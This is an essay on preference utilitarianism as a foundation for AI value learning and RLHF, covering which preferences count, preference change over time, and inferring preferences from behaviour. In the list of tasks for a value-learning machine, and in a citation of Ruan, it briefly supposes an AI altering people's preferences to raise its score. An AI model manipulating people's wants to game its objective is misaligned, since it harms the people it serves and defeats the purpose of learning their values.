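# Preference Utilitarianism as a Basis for AI Value Learning, and Its Problem with Time

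## Preference utilitarianism and value learning: the basic ideas

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that maximises the total satisfaction of the preferences of everyone it affects. It is a branch of utilitarianism, which holds that acts are right when they make things go as well as possible for everyone, counting each person equally. Jeremy Bentham and the other early utilitarians took "going well" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference utilitarians take it to mean that people get what they prefer. The view's best-known proponents have been the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer and the economist John Harsanyi.

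Much the same idea now guides a good deal of computer science. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that most work in this field treats those values as preferences and aims to satisfy them. They call this approach preferentist. Preferentism in the broad sense is any view that makes preference satisfaction the aim of ethics, welfare policy or AI alignment. All such views have trouble with time, because people want different things at different moments and anyone who adds up preferences needs a rule for which moments to include.

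### Preferences, utility and the sum

A preference is a comparative attitude in which someone favours A over B, whether or not they ever choose between them. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton become president in 2008 and that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico, though he could choose neither. A preference also belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes "she prefers X to Y" from "X is better than Y", which is a claim about X and Y, not about her.

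A utility function is a numerical scale for one person's preferences, with higher numbers for what that person prefers more. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters. If Ana likes tea best, then coffee, then water, the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent her preferences equally well. Theorists use gambles to give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. If Ana is offered either coffee for certain or a gamble that yields tea with probability p and water otherwise, and she is indifferent when p is 0.8, then coffee's utility is four-fifths of the way from water's to tea's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has such a scale and chooses as if to maximise its expected (probability-weighted) value. The scale's zero point and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

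Harsanyi thought such scales measure how much people care. His essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), reprinted in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, describes a Mr X who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Since he accepts those odds, winning must matter to him at least about a thousand times as much as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the stake. It might matter that much because he badly needs a car.

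Suppose three flatmates must choose between a quiet Friday and a party, and assume for now that their preferences can all be measured on the same scale.

| | Quiet evening | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 |
| Carl | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

A vote would go two to one for the party. The utilitarian sum favours the quiet evening, because Ana's preference (a gap of 7) outweighs Ben's and Carl's together (3 and 3). But this result depends on the common scale. Since Ben's unit is arbitrary, 8 and 14 describe his preferences just as well as 4 and 7, and with those numbers the party wins 22 to 20. Judging that one person's preference is stronger than another's requires an interpersonal comparison, which can't be derived from Ben's own ranking.

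### Why preferences and not pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarians, who count pleasure and pain, agree with preference utilitarians about most cases. The essayist Brian Tomasik estimates that his own selfish preferences match his selfish interest in happiness about 90% of the time. His *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) describes some cases where the two views disagree, such as people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them blissful experiences, and a monk who fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who turned down strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred suffering to losing the ability to think clearly. If the pain outweighed the pleasure he got from thinking, a hedonist must say that Freud chose what was worse for himself.

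Harsanyi's argument against hedonism is largely psychological. A sports fan enjoys her team's victory because she already wanted the team to win, so her pleasure can't explain why she wanted it. People also want real love and success, and would reject a fool's paradise that felt the same from inside. These points show fairly convincingly that people have aims besides pleasure, but a hedonist can accept all of this and still deny that achieving those aims is what makes a life go well.

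Hare argued for the preference view from the nature of moral language. In his 1976 essay in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, he argues that to judge that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation just like this one, whichever position one occupies in it. A landlord who judges that he ought to evict a tenant therefore prescribes his own eviction in the case where he is the tenant and has the tenant's desires rather than his own. He must consider every affected party in this way, counting himself as just one of them. Equal desires then carry equal weight, so he prescribes whatever satisfies them most overall.

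Harsanyi argues from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. He asks which social system a person would choose if they had the same chance of ending up in any of its n positions. A rational chooser maximises expected utility, which here is (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n, the average utility of the society. He also proved a theorem that derives a weighted sum of utilities from conditions on rational preference. His approach uses a principle he called preference autonomy, which is that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, the ultimate test can only be that person's own wants and preferences. By preferences, he and Hare both meant roughly what people would want if they had the facts and were thinking clearly, not every passing want. These are now usually called informed preferences.

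Singer adopted Hare's derivation and defended preference utilitarianism for much of his career, but has since given up the view. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, traces his first doubts to the 2011 edition of his book *Practical Ethics*, where he tried, awkwardly by his own account, to combine the preference view with the idea that happiness is good in itself. Discussions with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, his co-author on *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), persuaded him that hedonistic utilitarianism was the most defensible kind. He links this change to his coming to think that ethics is objective, which led him to drop the theory of moral language from which he had derived the preference view. His change of mind matters to anyone who relied on Hare's derivation, but it leaves Harsanyi's argument from equal chances largely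 unaffected, because that argument doesn't use the derivation.

### A theory of the good, a theory of right action, an instruction

People use the idea of satisfying preferences in three ways. It can be a theory of what is good for a person, on which a life goes better the more of that person's preferences are satisfied. It can also be a theory of right action, on which one ought to maximise satisfaction across everybody, or an instruction for a machine. Harsanyi (1998), in *A preference-based theory of well-being and a rule-utilitarian theory of morality*, treats personal well-being and morality as separate problems. The engineering use is distinct from both, and a flaw in the idea under one use need not be a flaw under another.

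In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best treatment. If he knew the facts he would prefer drug A, so on Harsanyi's theory A is better for him. That does not settle whether anyone may force him to take it. Harsanyi thought coercion was justified only to stop people from doing themselves intolerable damage or seriously harming bystanders. A machine instructed only to maximise Ron's informed preferences would have a standard for what is good for him but no limits on what it may do to him.

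The deep ecologist in Tomasik's essay prefers that nature stay untouched even where no human will ever see it. It is hard to believe that her life goes better because a valley she never hears of again stays wild. This is a difficulty for the theory that satisfying people's preferences makes their lives go better, but it gives software that manages her land no reason to ignore her wishes.

Whether preference utilitarianism is true is a separate question from whether a machine should be instructed to follow it. A convinced hedonist might still build a machine to satisfy preferences, believing that people's choices are the best available evidence of what makes them happy. And even a true theory of right action could be a terrible instruction for a machine that estimates total preference satisfaction badly. Harsanyi himself did not want people to calculate this total for each act. He was a rule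 utilitarian, who held that an act is right when it follows the general rule that would do the most good if everyone followed it.

### How machines learn what people want

Value learning means building a machine that works out what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The usual target is a reward function, the score a machine is trained to maximise, which here serves as an estimate of somebody's utility function. In one standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person's behaviour, assumes that the person is pursuing some reward function more or less competently, and searches for the function that best explains the behaviour. Researchers also use stated comparisons and ordinary language as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish narrow value learning, which aims to learn what people want within one task, such as buying groceries,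 from ambitious value learning, which aims to learn a person's values as a whole. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for safe machines belong at the ambitious end.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model using people's judgements of which outputs are better. Raters compare, say, two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a single score, and train the first model to produce answers that score highly. Nathan Lambert explains in *The Nature of Preferences* that the method was developed for tasks for which nobody can easily write down a reward function. For example, he asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who the president is, the question of which poem is better has no correct answer, so developers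 ask people. RLHF collects less information than the word "preference" suggests, because a rater who judges how well an answer follows its instructions says little about what she wants from life, or even what she will want from the chatbot next month.

### Why builders like preferences

Preferences are appealing partly because people's choices provide evidence of them. Harsanyi writes that economists turned to preferences because choices are public, while happiness is a matter of introspection. Engineers likewise have plenty of data on purchases, clicks and ratings, but no comparable record of anyone's pleasure. They sometimes ignore Harsanyi's condition that choices reveal preferences only when they express what the person really prefers, which they don't always do.

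Preferences also suit the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive such a number from a consistent set of preferences, but their theorem assumes that a person can rank any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone torn between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may have no ranking of the two, but a utility function would still assign one.

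Another reason to learn from people's preferences is to avoid imposing values on them. Harsanyi imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer could reasonably say that Peter misjudged his talents or his chances of a job. But saying that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject would subject his life to someone else's values, which Harsanyi called "a morally unacceptable imposition". A company whose product serves people in dozens of countries has an obvious reason to avoid this too. Learning from preferences doesn't remove the builder's influence, though, since somebody still decides whose ratings to collect and which of them to treat as mistakes.

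The preference view also respects people's own judgement about their lives. Tomasik notes that one can imagine the happiness view justifying dragging unwilling people into pleasure chambers for their own good, and that this is less likely on the preference view. He compares the preference view to the Golden Rule, because he would want his own preferences satisfied and would not always want to be happier.

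These attractions favour different preferences. A drug addict may decide, after careful thought, to quit and yet keep buying drugs. A machine can observe his purchases, but respecting his judgement requires it to follow his decision to quit. Harsanyi sided with the decision. A builder who values preferences because they are observable and because following them respects autonomy has to say which reason takes priority here.

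### Three problems with time

Discussions of preferences and time often run together three problems that need different treatment. The flatmates can illustrate all of them.

Suppose that every Monday Ana plans to spend Friday night asleep, and every Friday she joins the party, having learned nothing new in between. This is time inconsistency, in which later choices predictably depart from an earlier plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, yet prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50, although the extra wait is one day in both cases. If this person still prefers one apple immediately to two a day later when day 50 arrives, they will take the one apple and abandon their plan. Economists usually explain this by present bias, an extra weight on costs and benefits that arrive now. Ana may be clear about which of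 her two choices she endorses, and in that case the machine's main task is to avoid treating her lapses as evidence of what she wants.

Suppose instead that Ana finishes her degree and comes to love parties for their own sake. This is preference change, which is more than a change of belief. Someone who gives up fluoride toothpaste because she no longer believes it prevents cavities still wants healthy teeth, whereas Ana now wants something else. Even perfect knowledge of the earlier and the later Ana would not settle which of them should decide whether to sign a three-year lease on a quiet street. Strohmaier and Messerli devote a third of *Preference Change* to how anyone can choose rationally when their preferences might change. A machine that assists the same person for twenty years cannot avoid the question as easily as the founders of preference utilitarianism mostly did. Hare called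 the balance between present and future desires a difficult problem and left it to the theory of prudence, and Harsanyi defined a person's utility by present preferences alone.

Finally, the group itself can change, as when Ben moves out and Dora moves in. On a larger scale, people are born and die, and a policy can affect who will exist to have preferences. This problem would remain even if everyone were perfectly consistent and never changed their minds. Hare and Harsanyi disagreed outright about it. Hare preferred to maximize total utility, while Harsanyi thought average utility gave far better results. The two measures rank every option alike while the group stays fixed, but they can conflict when its size changes. Adding a fourth person with a utility of 4 to three people who have 8 each raises the total from 24 to 28 but lowers the average from 8 to 7.

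A machine that is to act on behalf of these people has several things to get right, and errors travel between them: if it misreads Ana's late Fridays as a love of parties, it will put the wrong number into any sum. It must

1. decide which preferences count, for example whether to include those that rest on false beliefs or on spite;
2. infer them from behaviour, including behaviour that goes against the person's own plans;
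3. settle which moment's preferences rule when someone's values change, and whose preferences count as people come and go;
4. avoid altering the preferences it is there to satisfy, since talking Ana into liking parties might be the cheapest way to a high score;
5. add up the preferences of different people on some common scale.

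## Deciding which preferences count

The simplest rule would count every preference that anyone has, regardless of its content or origin. Philosophers have tested this rule mainly as an account of what is good for a person, and Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* surveys the results. On the simplest version, a person benefits whenever something she wants happens, even if she never finds out. Most preferentists exclude some preferences. The builder of a machine also decides which preferences count, even if unintentionally, when choosing the data it will learn from.

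### Mistakes and cravings

Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so excluding things people want only as a means to something else would not exclude this preference. The usual solution is to count informed preferences, which here are the ones he would have if he knew about the allergy. Harsanyi calls these "true" preferences, as opposed to the "manifest" ones that show in behaviour. He also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's urge to wash again, or tastes that people talk themselves into because they are fashionable. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more demanding test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. Under this test, a desire counts as rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly bringing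 the relevant facts to mind.

Heathwood has argued that we can explain why eating the pie is bad for the man without working out what he would want if he knew everything. Eating it is good for him in itself, but bad for him overall because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as not feeling sick and going for a hike. A machine built on this principle would warn him against eating the pie because it predicted that frustration, without replacing his preferences with better ones.

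But adding up all of someone's present and future desires causes a different problem. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another injection, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, provided you don't wait more than an hour. Suppose that your wish not to be an addict has a total weight of 50 and each morning's desire has a weight of 10. After six mornings the injections have satisfied more desire than the addiction has frustrated, so the sum implies that the drug has improved your life, even though few people would accept the offer.

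Parfit shows that we can't ignore every desire a person would rather not have. Someone in agony wants the pain to stop and would much rather not have that desire, but if it didn't count, agony would not be bad for anybody. He prefers to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. On that rule, becoming an addict would be bad for you because you prefer not to become one. Heathwood objects that animals, and people who live in the moment, may have no global preferences, yet their lives can still go well or badly. He thinks it more promising to count only desires for things the person finds truly appealing, and to ignore mere dispositions to get something.

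The choice of which preferences to count matters to anyone who learns preferences from usage data. Someone who opens an app sixty times a day satisfies sixty small wants. A builder who adds up those wants will judge the app a success, even if the user wishes she had never installed it.

### Wishes about the rest of the world

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could simulate any experience you wanted. *The Desire Machine* reports that most people have the intuition that plugging in would not be good for them. Preferentists can explain this intuition by pointing out that a perfect illusion of writing a novel doesn't satisfy the wish to write one. A preference can therefore go unsatisfied without the person noticing. Tomasik gives the example of a guest who is tempted to read a diary marked private while its owner is in the shower. Reading it goes against the owner's preference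 even if she never learns of it. An AI that counted only the frustrations people notice would not count secretly reading a diary, or telling a lie that no one detects, as a harm.

Parfit's best-known example, by contrast, suggests that some preferences should not count. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what doctors believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting her to recover. They never meet again, and she is cured without his knowledge. If every satisfied desire counts, her cure makes his life go better, which Parfit finds implausible. He considers a narrower view, the Success Theory, that counts only preferences about one's own life, though the distinction is a fine one. An exiled father wants his children to do well, and one of them dies in an avalanche that he never hears about. On the Success Theory, this does not make his life worse. But if a child ends up unemployable because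 of the education the father chose, the father's life goes worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not.

Mark Overvold proposed a sharper test, which counts a desire only if it could not be fulfilled at a time when the person did not exist. This excludes the desire for the stranger's recovery, but also a lifelong fan's desire for her team to win. Heathwood suggests requiring that the person be aware of the outcome. The fan then benefits when she watches her team win, and Parfit benefits if news of the cure reaches him, but a spouse's undiscovered affair does no harm. None of these three restrictions gives the result most people would expect in all three cases.

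Someone building a machine may not need to settle this, just as the software that managed the deep ecologist's land did not. Adding up many people's preferences raises a different problem, which Tomasik calls double counting. If Ben and Carl both want Ana to be happy, counting their wishes as well as hers means that three people's preferences support her happiness, while only one person's supports a friendless neighbour's. Being popular should not entitle anyone to more. But excluding all preferences about others' lives would also exclude the wish to end poverty or stop cruelty to animals, which some people care about more than their own comfort. Tomasik thinks double counting matters less in practice than in theory, since most people reserve much of their concern for themselves.

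### Malicious preferences

Some people want others to suffer. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments, such as "money burning" games, in which players make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. Better information would not reliably remove such wishes. Parfit imagines a man who knows all the alternatives and would still most like to spend his life secretly causing as much pain as he can.

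A utilitarian could count malicious preferences and trust the victims' preferences to outweigh them. That may work when there is one sadist and one victim, but it can fail when many people share the malicious preference. If a thousand people would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from seeing a man humiliated, and he would lose 600, humiliating him would raise total satisfaction by 400.

Harsanyi therefore excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum, even when they belong to a person's true preferences. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can never oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". This need not conflict with his principle that people's own preferences decide what is good for them. Harsanyi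 can grant that revenge would be good for the avenger and still deny that anyone else has a duty to help.

The exclusion is hard to apply because resentment and a sense of injustice can look alike. A nurse who wants her hospital to cut the director's bonus may envy him, or she may think that he took money meant for patients. Classifying her preference requires a view about who deserves what, which her preferences alone don't provide. Harsanyi wrote that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate, and he noted that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, opposed excluding antisocial preferences at all. The case for some exclusion is still strong, since without it anyone's misery could be justified if enough people wanted it. But that is a moral reason, which more information about what people want would not supply.

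### Preferences formed under deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1982) uses the fox to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options. If only preferences matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them.

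The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued, as a central objection to preference-based ethics, that people can adjust their preferences to severe deprivation. A woman whose family never let her attend school or earn her own money may sincerely say that she wants neither. A government or a machine that relies on her stated preferences would then have a reason to give her little.

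Full information won't necessarily change her answer, and Elster's example of farm labourers shows why. The labourers earn less than factory workers but would rather stay in the countryside. Sen pointed out that their reluctance to move need not mean they would always dislike the city. Elster adds that a change of heart after the move could have two causes. The labourers might have learned what city life is like, in which case a defender of informed preferences can give their later view more weight. Or they might have resigned themselves to it, and would resign themselves to the countryside again if they returned. They would then prefer whichever place they were living in, and a theory that uses only rankings could not determine where they should live. A utilitarian who can measure strength of satisfaction may still compare the two lives, but a person who has learned to want very little can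 score very well in that comparison.

Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a study of the US army, which found more frustration with the promotion system in services that offered better chances of promotion. One explanation is that good prospects made soldiers expect too much. Elster suggests instead that frequent and fair promotions led soldiers to stop telling themselves that rank wasn't worth having. If he is right, a machine that scored the two systems by how content soldiers were would recommend the one that gave them less opportunity.

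Discounting every preference that fits a person's circumstances would be a mistake too. Most people have accepted that they can't have something they wanted, and Stoics and Buddhists do this deliberately. Elster calls the deliberate kind character planning and distinguishes it from adaptation, which happens without the person's awareness and tends to leave people humbler than their situation requires. A man in an imperfect marriage might come to dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he might learn to appreciate his wife. According to Elster, telling such cases apart generally requires examining how the want came about, and records of choices seldom include that history. The problem grows when a system shapes the wants it serves. Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems could become highly effective at satisfying wants they helped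 to create.

It also seems disrespectful to tell poor people that their preferences don't count because they are poor. When we suspect that someone's preferences have adapted to their circumstances, it is safer to offer them more options and ask again later than to decide for them.

### How the exclusions change a sum

The three flatmates show how much can depend on these rules. As before, Ana prefers a quiet Friday by 7, and Ben and Carl each prefer a party by 3. Now add some background:

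- Ana's preference would fall to 4 if she knew that the university had cancelled her Saturday exam.
- Ben will be away on Friday, and wants the party only because he thinks student flats ought to have them.
- Half of Ana's remaining preference is a wish to take revenge on Carl by spoiling his evening herself, which makes it a wish about her own life too.
- Carl used to long for quiet, but talked himself out of it after years in noisy flats.

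| Rule, each added to the last | Ana (quiet) | Ben (party) | Carl (party) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 7 | 3 | 3 | Quiet by 1 |
| Correct false beliefs | 4 | 3 | 3 | Party by 2 |
| Drop wishes not about one's own life | 4 | 0 | 3 | Quiet by 1 |
| Drop malice | 2 | 0 | 3 | Party by 1 |
| Drop adaptive preferences | 2 | 0 | 0 | Quiet by 2 |

This example uses numbers that make every rule reverse the result, which would be unusual in practice. But serious philosophers have defended each of the rules, and two builders who both sincerely claimed to satisfy the flatmates' preferences could recommend opposite plans for the evening. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows how much of Ana's preference comes from spite, which her behaviour doesn't reveal.

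### Why start from preferences at all

With so many exceptions, it might seem simpler to list what is good for people, whether or not they want it. Objective list theories take this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* places them alongside hedonist and desire theories as one of the three standard kinds. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty.

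The best reason to keep preferences central comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. He argued that whatever is good for a person must connect with what that person "would find in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. Suppose a benefactor gives a lifetime of opera tickets to a man who hates opera and would still hate it however much he learned about it. It is hard to see how the gift could be good for him in itself, whatever the merits of opera, and Railton's condition explains why. The condition still allows education to be good for the woman who never went to school, because she might well find it attractive if she knew what it could offer her.

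The condition is weaker than preferentism, though. It lets people's attitudes rule out some things as good for them, but it does not imply that things are good because people want them. Someone could hold that friendship is good for people because of what friendship is, while accepting that it benefits only those capable of caring about it.

### The idealised self

Railton's condition also causes difficulties for the theory of informed preferences. James Griffin pointed out that if he fully appreciated everything there is to want, he would want much that he doesn't want now, such as caviar. Giving him caviar today would not benefit him, because he hasn't acquired the taste. Yet the theory implies that it would, since his better-informed self would want it. The more knowledge and experience we imagine a person having, the less that imagined person's tastes may suit the actual person.

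Railton's own version avoids this by appealing to what Griffin's idealised self would want the actual Griffin to have, rather than what he would want for himself. This idealised self, known as an ideal advisor, might well advise against caviar, but he would not necessarily be kind. Heathwood imagines an advisor so disgusted by his former ignorance that he wishes his former self ill. One could stipulate that the advisor cares only about the actual person's well-being, but then the theory would be circular, because it would define what is good for someone as whatever a person who wanted what is good for them would choose.

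There is also more than one way to idealise a person. Peter, the gifted young man who might become a mathematician or a historian, could spend a year in the archives before trying mathematical research, or the reverse. If his first experience shapes his taste for the second, there may be two fully informed Peters who want different careers. Tomasik admits that different procedures may give significantly different results and finds this troubling, but would still rather pick a plausible procedure than have none.

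In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend this family of theories as a basis for the goals of very powerful machines. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". They hope that reflection would remove contradictions, allow for moral progress and bring people closer together. For example, if one man wants to worship Jesus and another Allah, their desires might converge once both learn that neither exists. This example shows how much a builder would have to decide in advance, because the machine needs an answer to a disputed religious question before it can "inform" anybody. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open which procedure to use, whose values to put through it and how far those values would converge.

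Value judgements enter in other ways too. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. This man might go on counting even if he properly understood what else he could do, though many people feel sure that he would stop. Heathwood reports a suspicion that philosophers who deny that he might go on are unconsciously assuming that ideal reflection removes desires for things that aren't worth having. According to Parfit, Henry Sidgwick saw the problem more than a century ago. Sidgwick worked out a definition of a person's good in terms of fully informed desire, noted that it involved no value judgement, and then rejected it in favour of what the person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

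These objections are most damaging to the ambitious versions, which replace a person's preferences with those of a wiser version of her. A modest version corrects only what she would call a mistake herself, as Heathwood would if somebody told him about his allergy. Somebody must still judge which facts to mention and how vividly, but she can check the result, whereas nobody can ask the fully informed Griffin what he prefers. The drawback of a modest version is that it leaves the grass-counter's preference unchanged and probably does too little for people who have adapted to deprivation.

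### Preferences as products of reasons and values

A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong place to start. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A preference for one film over another ranks the films but leaves out the judgement that one is funny, honest or beautiful. They suggest modelling decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by several such qualities, weigh the evaluations against one another where they can, and then choose. Preferences in the economist's sense appear only at the second stage.

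The reasons behind people's preferences matter whenever a machine has to predict their choices about something new. Suppose two shoppers always choose beans over beef, one to protect her heart and the other to spare cattle. Their recorded preferences are identical. When a shop starts selling beef grown from cells without slaughter, the second shopper may want it and the first may not, and the machine can't predict this unless it has learned why they chose beans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory covers only how people should pursue the ends they have, not whether those ends are acceptable or where they should come from.

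The best preferentist reply is Harsanyi's response to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that people desire things like friendship because they understand that these things are good. Harsanyi accepted that considered preferences rest on reasons, but argued that more basic desires explain why those reasons move people. Someone choosing between two concerts considers the quality of the music, the price and whether friends will be there, but how desirable she finds each of these depends on her own attitudes, which come from her temperament, experiences and society. Harsanyi argued that friendship is good for human beings because it satisfies desires that nearly all of them share. It would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who took no pleasure in company, even if they saw how useful allies could be.

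Harsanyi's reply shows that preferentists can admit reasons without giving up their theory, but it doesn't refute Scanlon. Friendship could be worthless to creatures who can't enjoy it and still be good for humans because of what it is. Railton's condition was compatible with this kind of view too. Nor does the reply help with the beans example, because even if all reasons ultimately rest on desires, a machine that records only rankings will generalise badly.

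Asking people for their reasons is not a complete solution either. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Very few noticed, and those who didn't readily explained their "choice". One cited the smile, although he had picked a solemn face. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reasons may not always cause what people do, but answer that reasons can still justify it. That seems right, but a machine then has to learn which of their stated reasons people would stand by.

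### People who don't want utilitarianism

People also have preferences about how moral decisions are made. Many dislike utilitarianism and want governments and doctors to keep promises and respect rights even when doing otherwise would increase total preference satisfaction. These preferences are often strong, and a preference utilitarian has no obvious ground for ignoring them. If enough people hold them strongly enough, preference utilitarianism will imply that nobody should govern by it.

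Harsanyi dealt with a related complaint, that utilitarianism would regulate every minute of people's lives, by giving freedom a value. Let W₁ be the social utility of the best available act, W₂ that of a slightly worse one, and V the utility people get from being free to choose between them. He held that the second act is also permissible as long as W₂ + V ≥ W₁. If an afternoon's volunteering is worth 100, an afternoon with a novel 95, and the freedom to choose 8, then reading the novel is permissible, because 103 is more than 100. One could likewise add the value of satisfying people's wish not to live under utilitarian rule. But this will not satisfy people who object to trading rights against total utility, because it still weighs their objection against other utilities, and they want certain things not to be weighed at all.

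Utilitarians can also reply that utilitarianism is a standard for judging acts and rules, and that people may meet it better if they don't think about it when deciding what to do. This explains why a good utilitarian society might not look utilitarian, but it doesn't address the preferences of people who reject the standard itself. Excluding those preferences because they concern other people's lives is no more convincing, since how others may treat you is part of your own life.

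Informed people might accept utilitarianism, or they might dislike it more. Finding out would require choosing a method of informing them, and people have preferences about that too. A preference utilitarian who consults those preferences must decide whether to take them as they are or idealise them first, which raises the same question again. Eventually someone has to choose the method on grounds other than the preferences it is supposed to correct.

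## Inferring preferences from people who act against their own plans

A builder who has decided which preferences count still has to find out what they are. People can state some of them, but most of the available evidence is behaviour. To infer preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how people choose. If the model leaves out a way people regularly fail to do what they want, the machine will wrongly infer a preference from the failure. Present bias is one of the best-studied failures of this kind, and it could explain why Ana plans every Monday to sleep on Friday but spends every Friday at a party.

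### From choices to numbers

The simplest way to infer preferences from choices is to assume that people always choose the option they most prefer. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. A single slip would contradict this assumption, so machine learning researchers usually assume instead that people are more likely to choose an option the more they prefer it.

The most common version is the Boltzmann model. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(α × U), where U is the option's expected utility and α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When α is 0, the choices are random, and as α grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of choosing an option by the same factor, about 2.7 when α is 1.

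With only two options and α set to 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which engineers use to train reward models in RLHF:

P(A over B) = exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Suppose a reward model scores two poems about a goldfish, giving one a 2 and the other a 1. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring poem is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. In training, engineers collect many comparisons and adjust the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If 73 raters in 100 prefer one poem, its score ends up about 1 higher than the other's.

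Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for the Boltzmann model. For example, it assumes as little as possible beyond what the observed behaviour implies, and it describes someone who must spend effort to find out which option is best. But it has some odd consequences. The odds between two options never depend on what else is available. If Carl is equally likely to choose a café or a donut shop, opening an identical donut shop next door raises the predicted chance that he eats donuts from a half to two-thirds. The model also can't separate strong preferences from careful choosing (a higher α). Choosing one option over another 73% of the time fits a utility gap of 1 if α is 1, but it also fits a gap of 2 if α is a half.

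A more serious problem is that the model treats mistakes as random noise. If Ana joins the party on eight Fridays out of ten, a machine using this model with α at 1 will infer that she values the party about 1.4 units more than sleep. Watching more Fridays will only make it more confident. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

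The same problem affects ratings. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), RLHF relies on the premise that people's expressed preferences reflect their intentions, but raters often reason in simplified, short-sighted ways, and people are more prone to bias under time pressure. Lambert adds that raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, while the training method treats each label as independent.

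### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't learn both people's preferences and their errors from behaviour alone, however much data it has. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The machine observes only the actions, and for any reward function, there is some planner that would produce exactly those actions. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same actions whatever the person wanted.

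Suppose Ben takes coffee (A) when he could have had tea (B). At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of coffee | Value of tea | How Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes coffee | 1 | 0 | Takes the option he values most |
| Anti-rational, likes tea | 0 | 1 | Takes the option he values least |
| Indifferent, has a habit | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee whatever its value |

A machine meant to bring Ben a drink he likes should bring coffee if the explanation in the first row is correct, tea if the second is, and either if the third is. Watching him for longer won't show which is correct, since we can extend each explanation to cover everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't depend on a shortage of data, because they assume the machine can already predict the person's every action.

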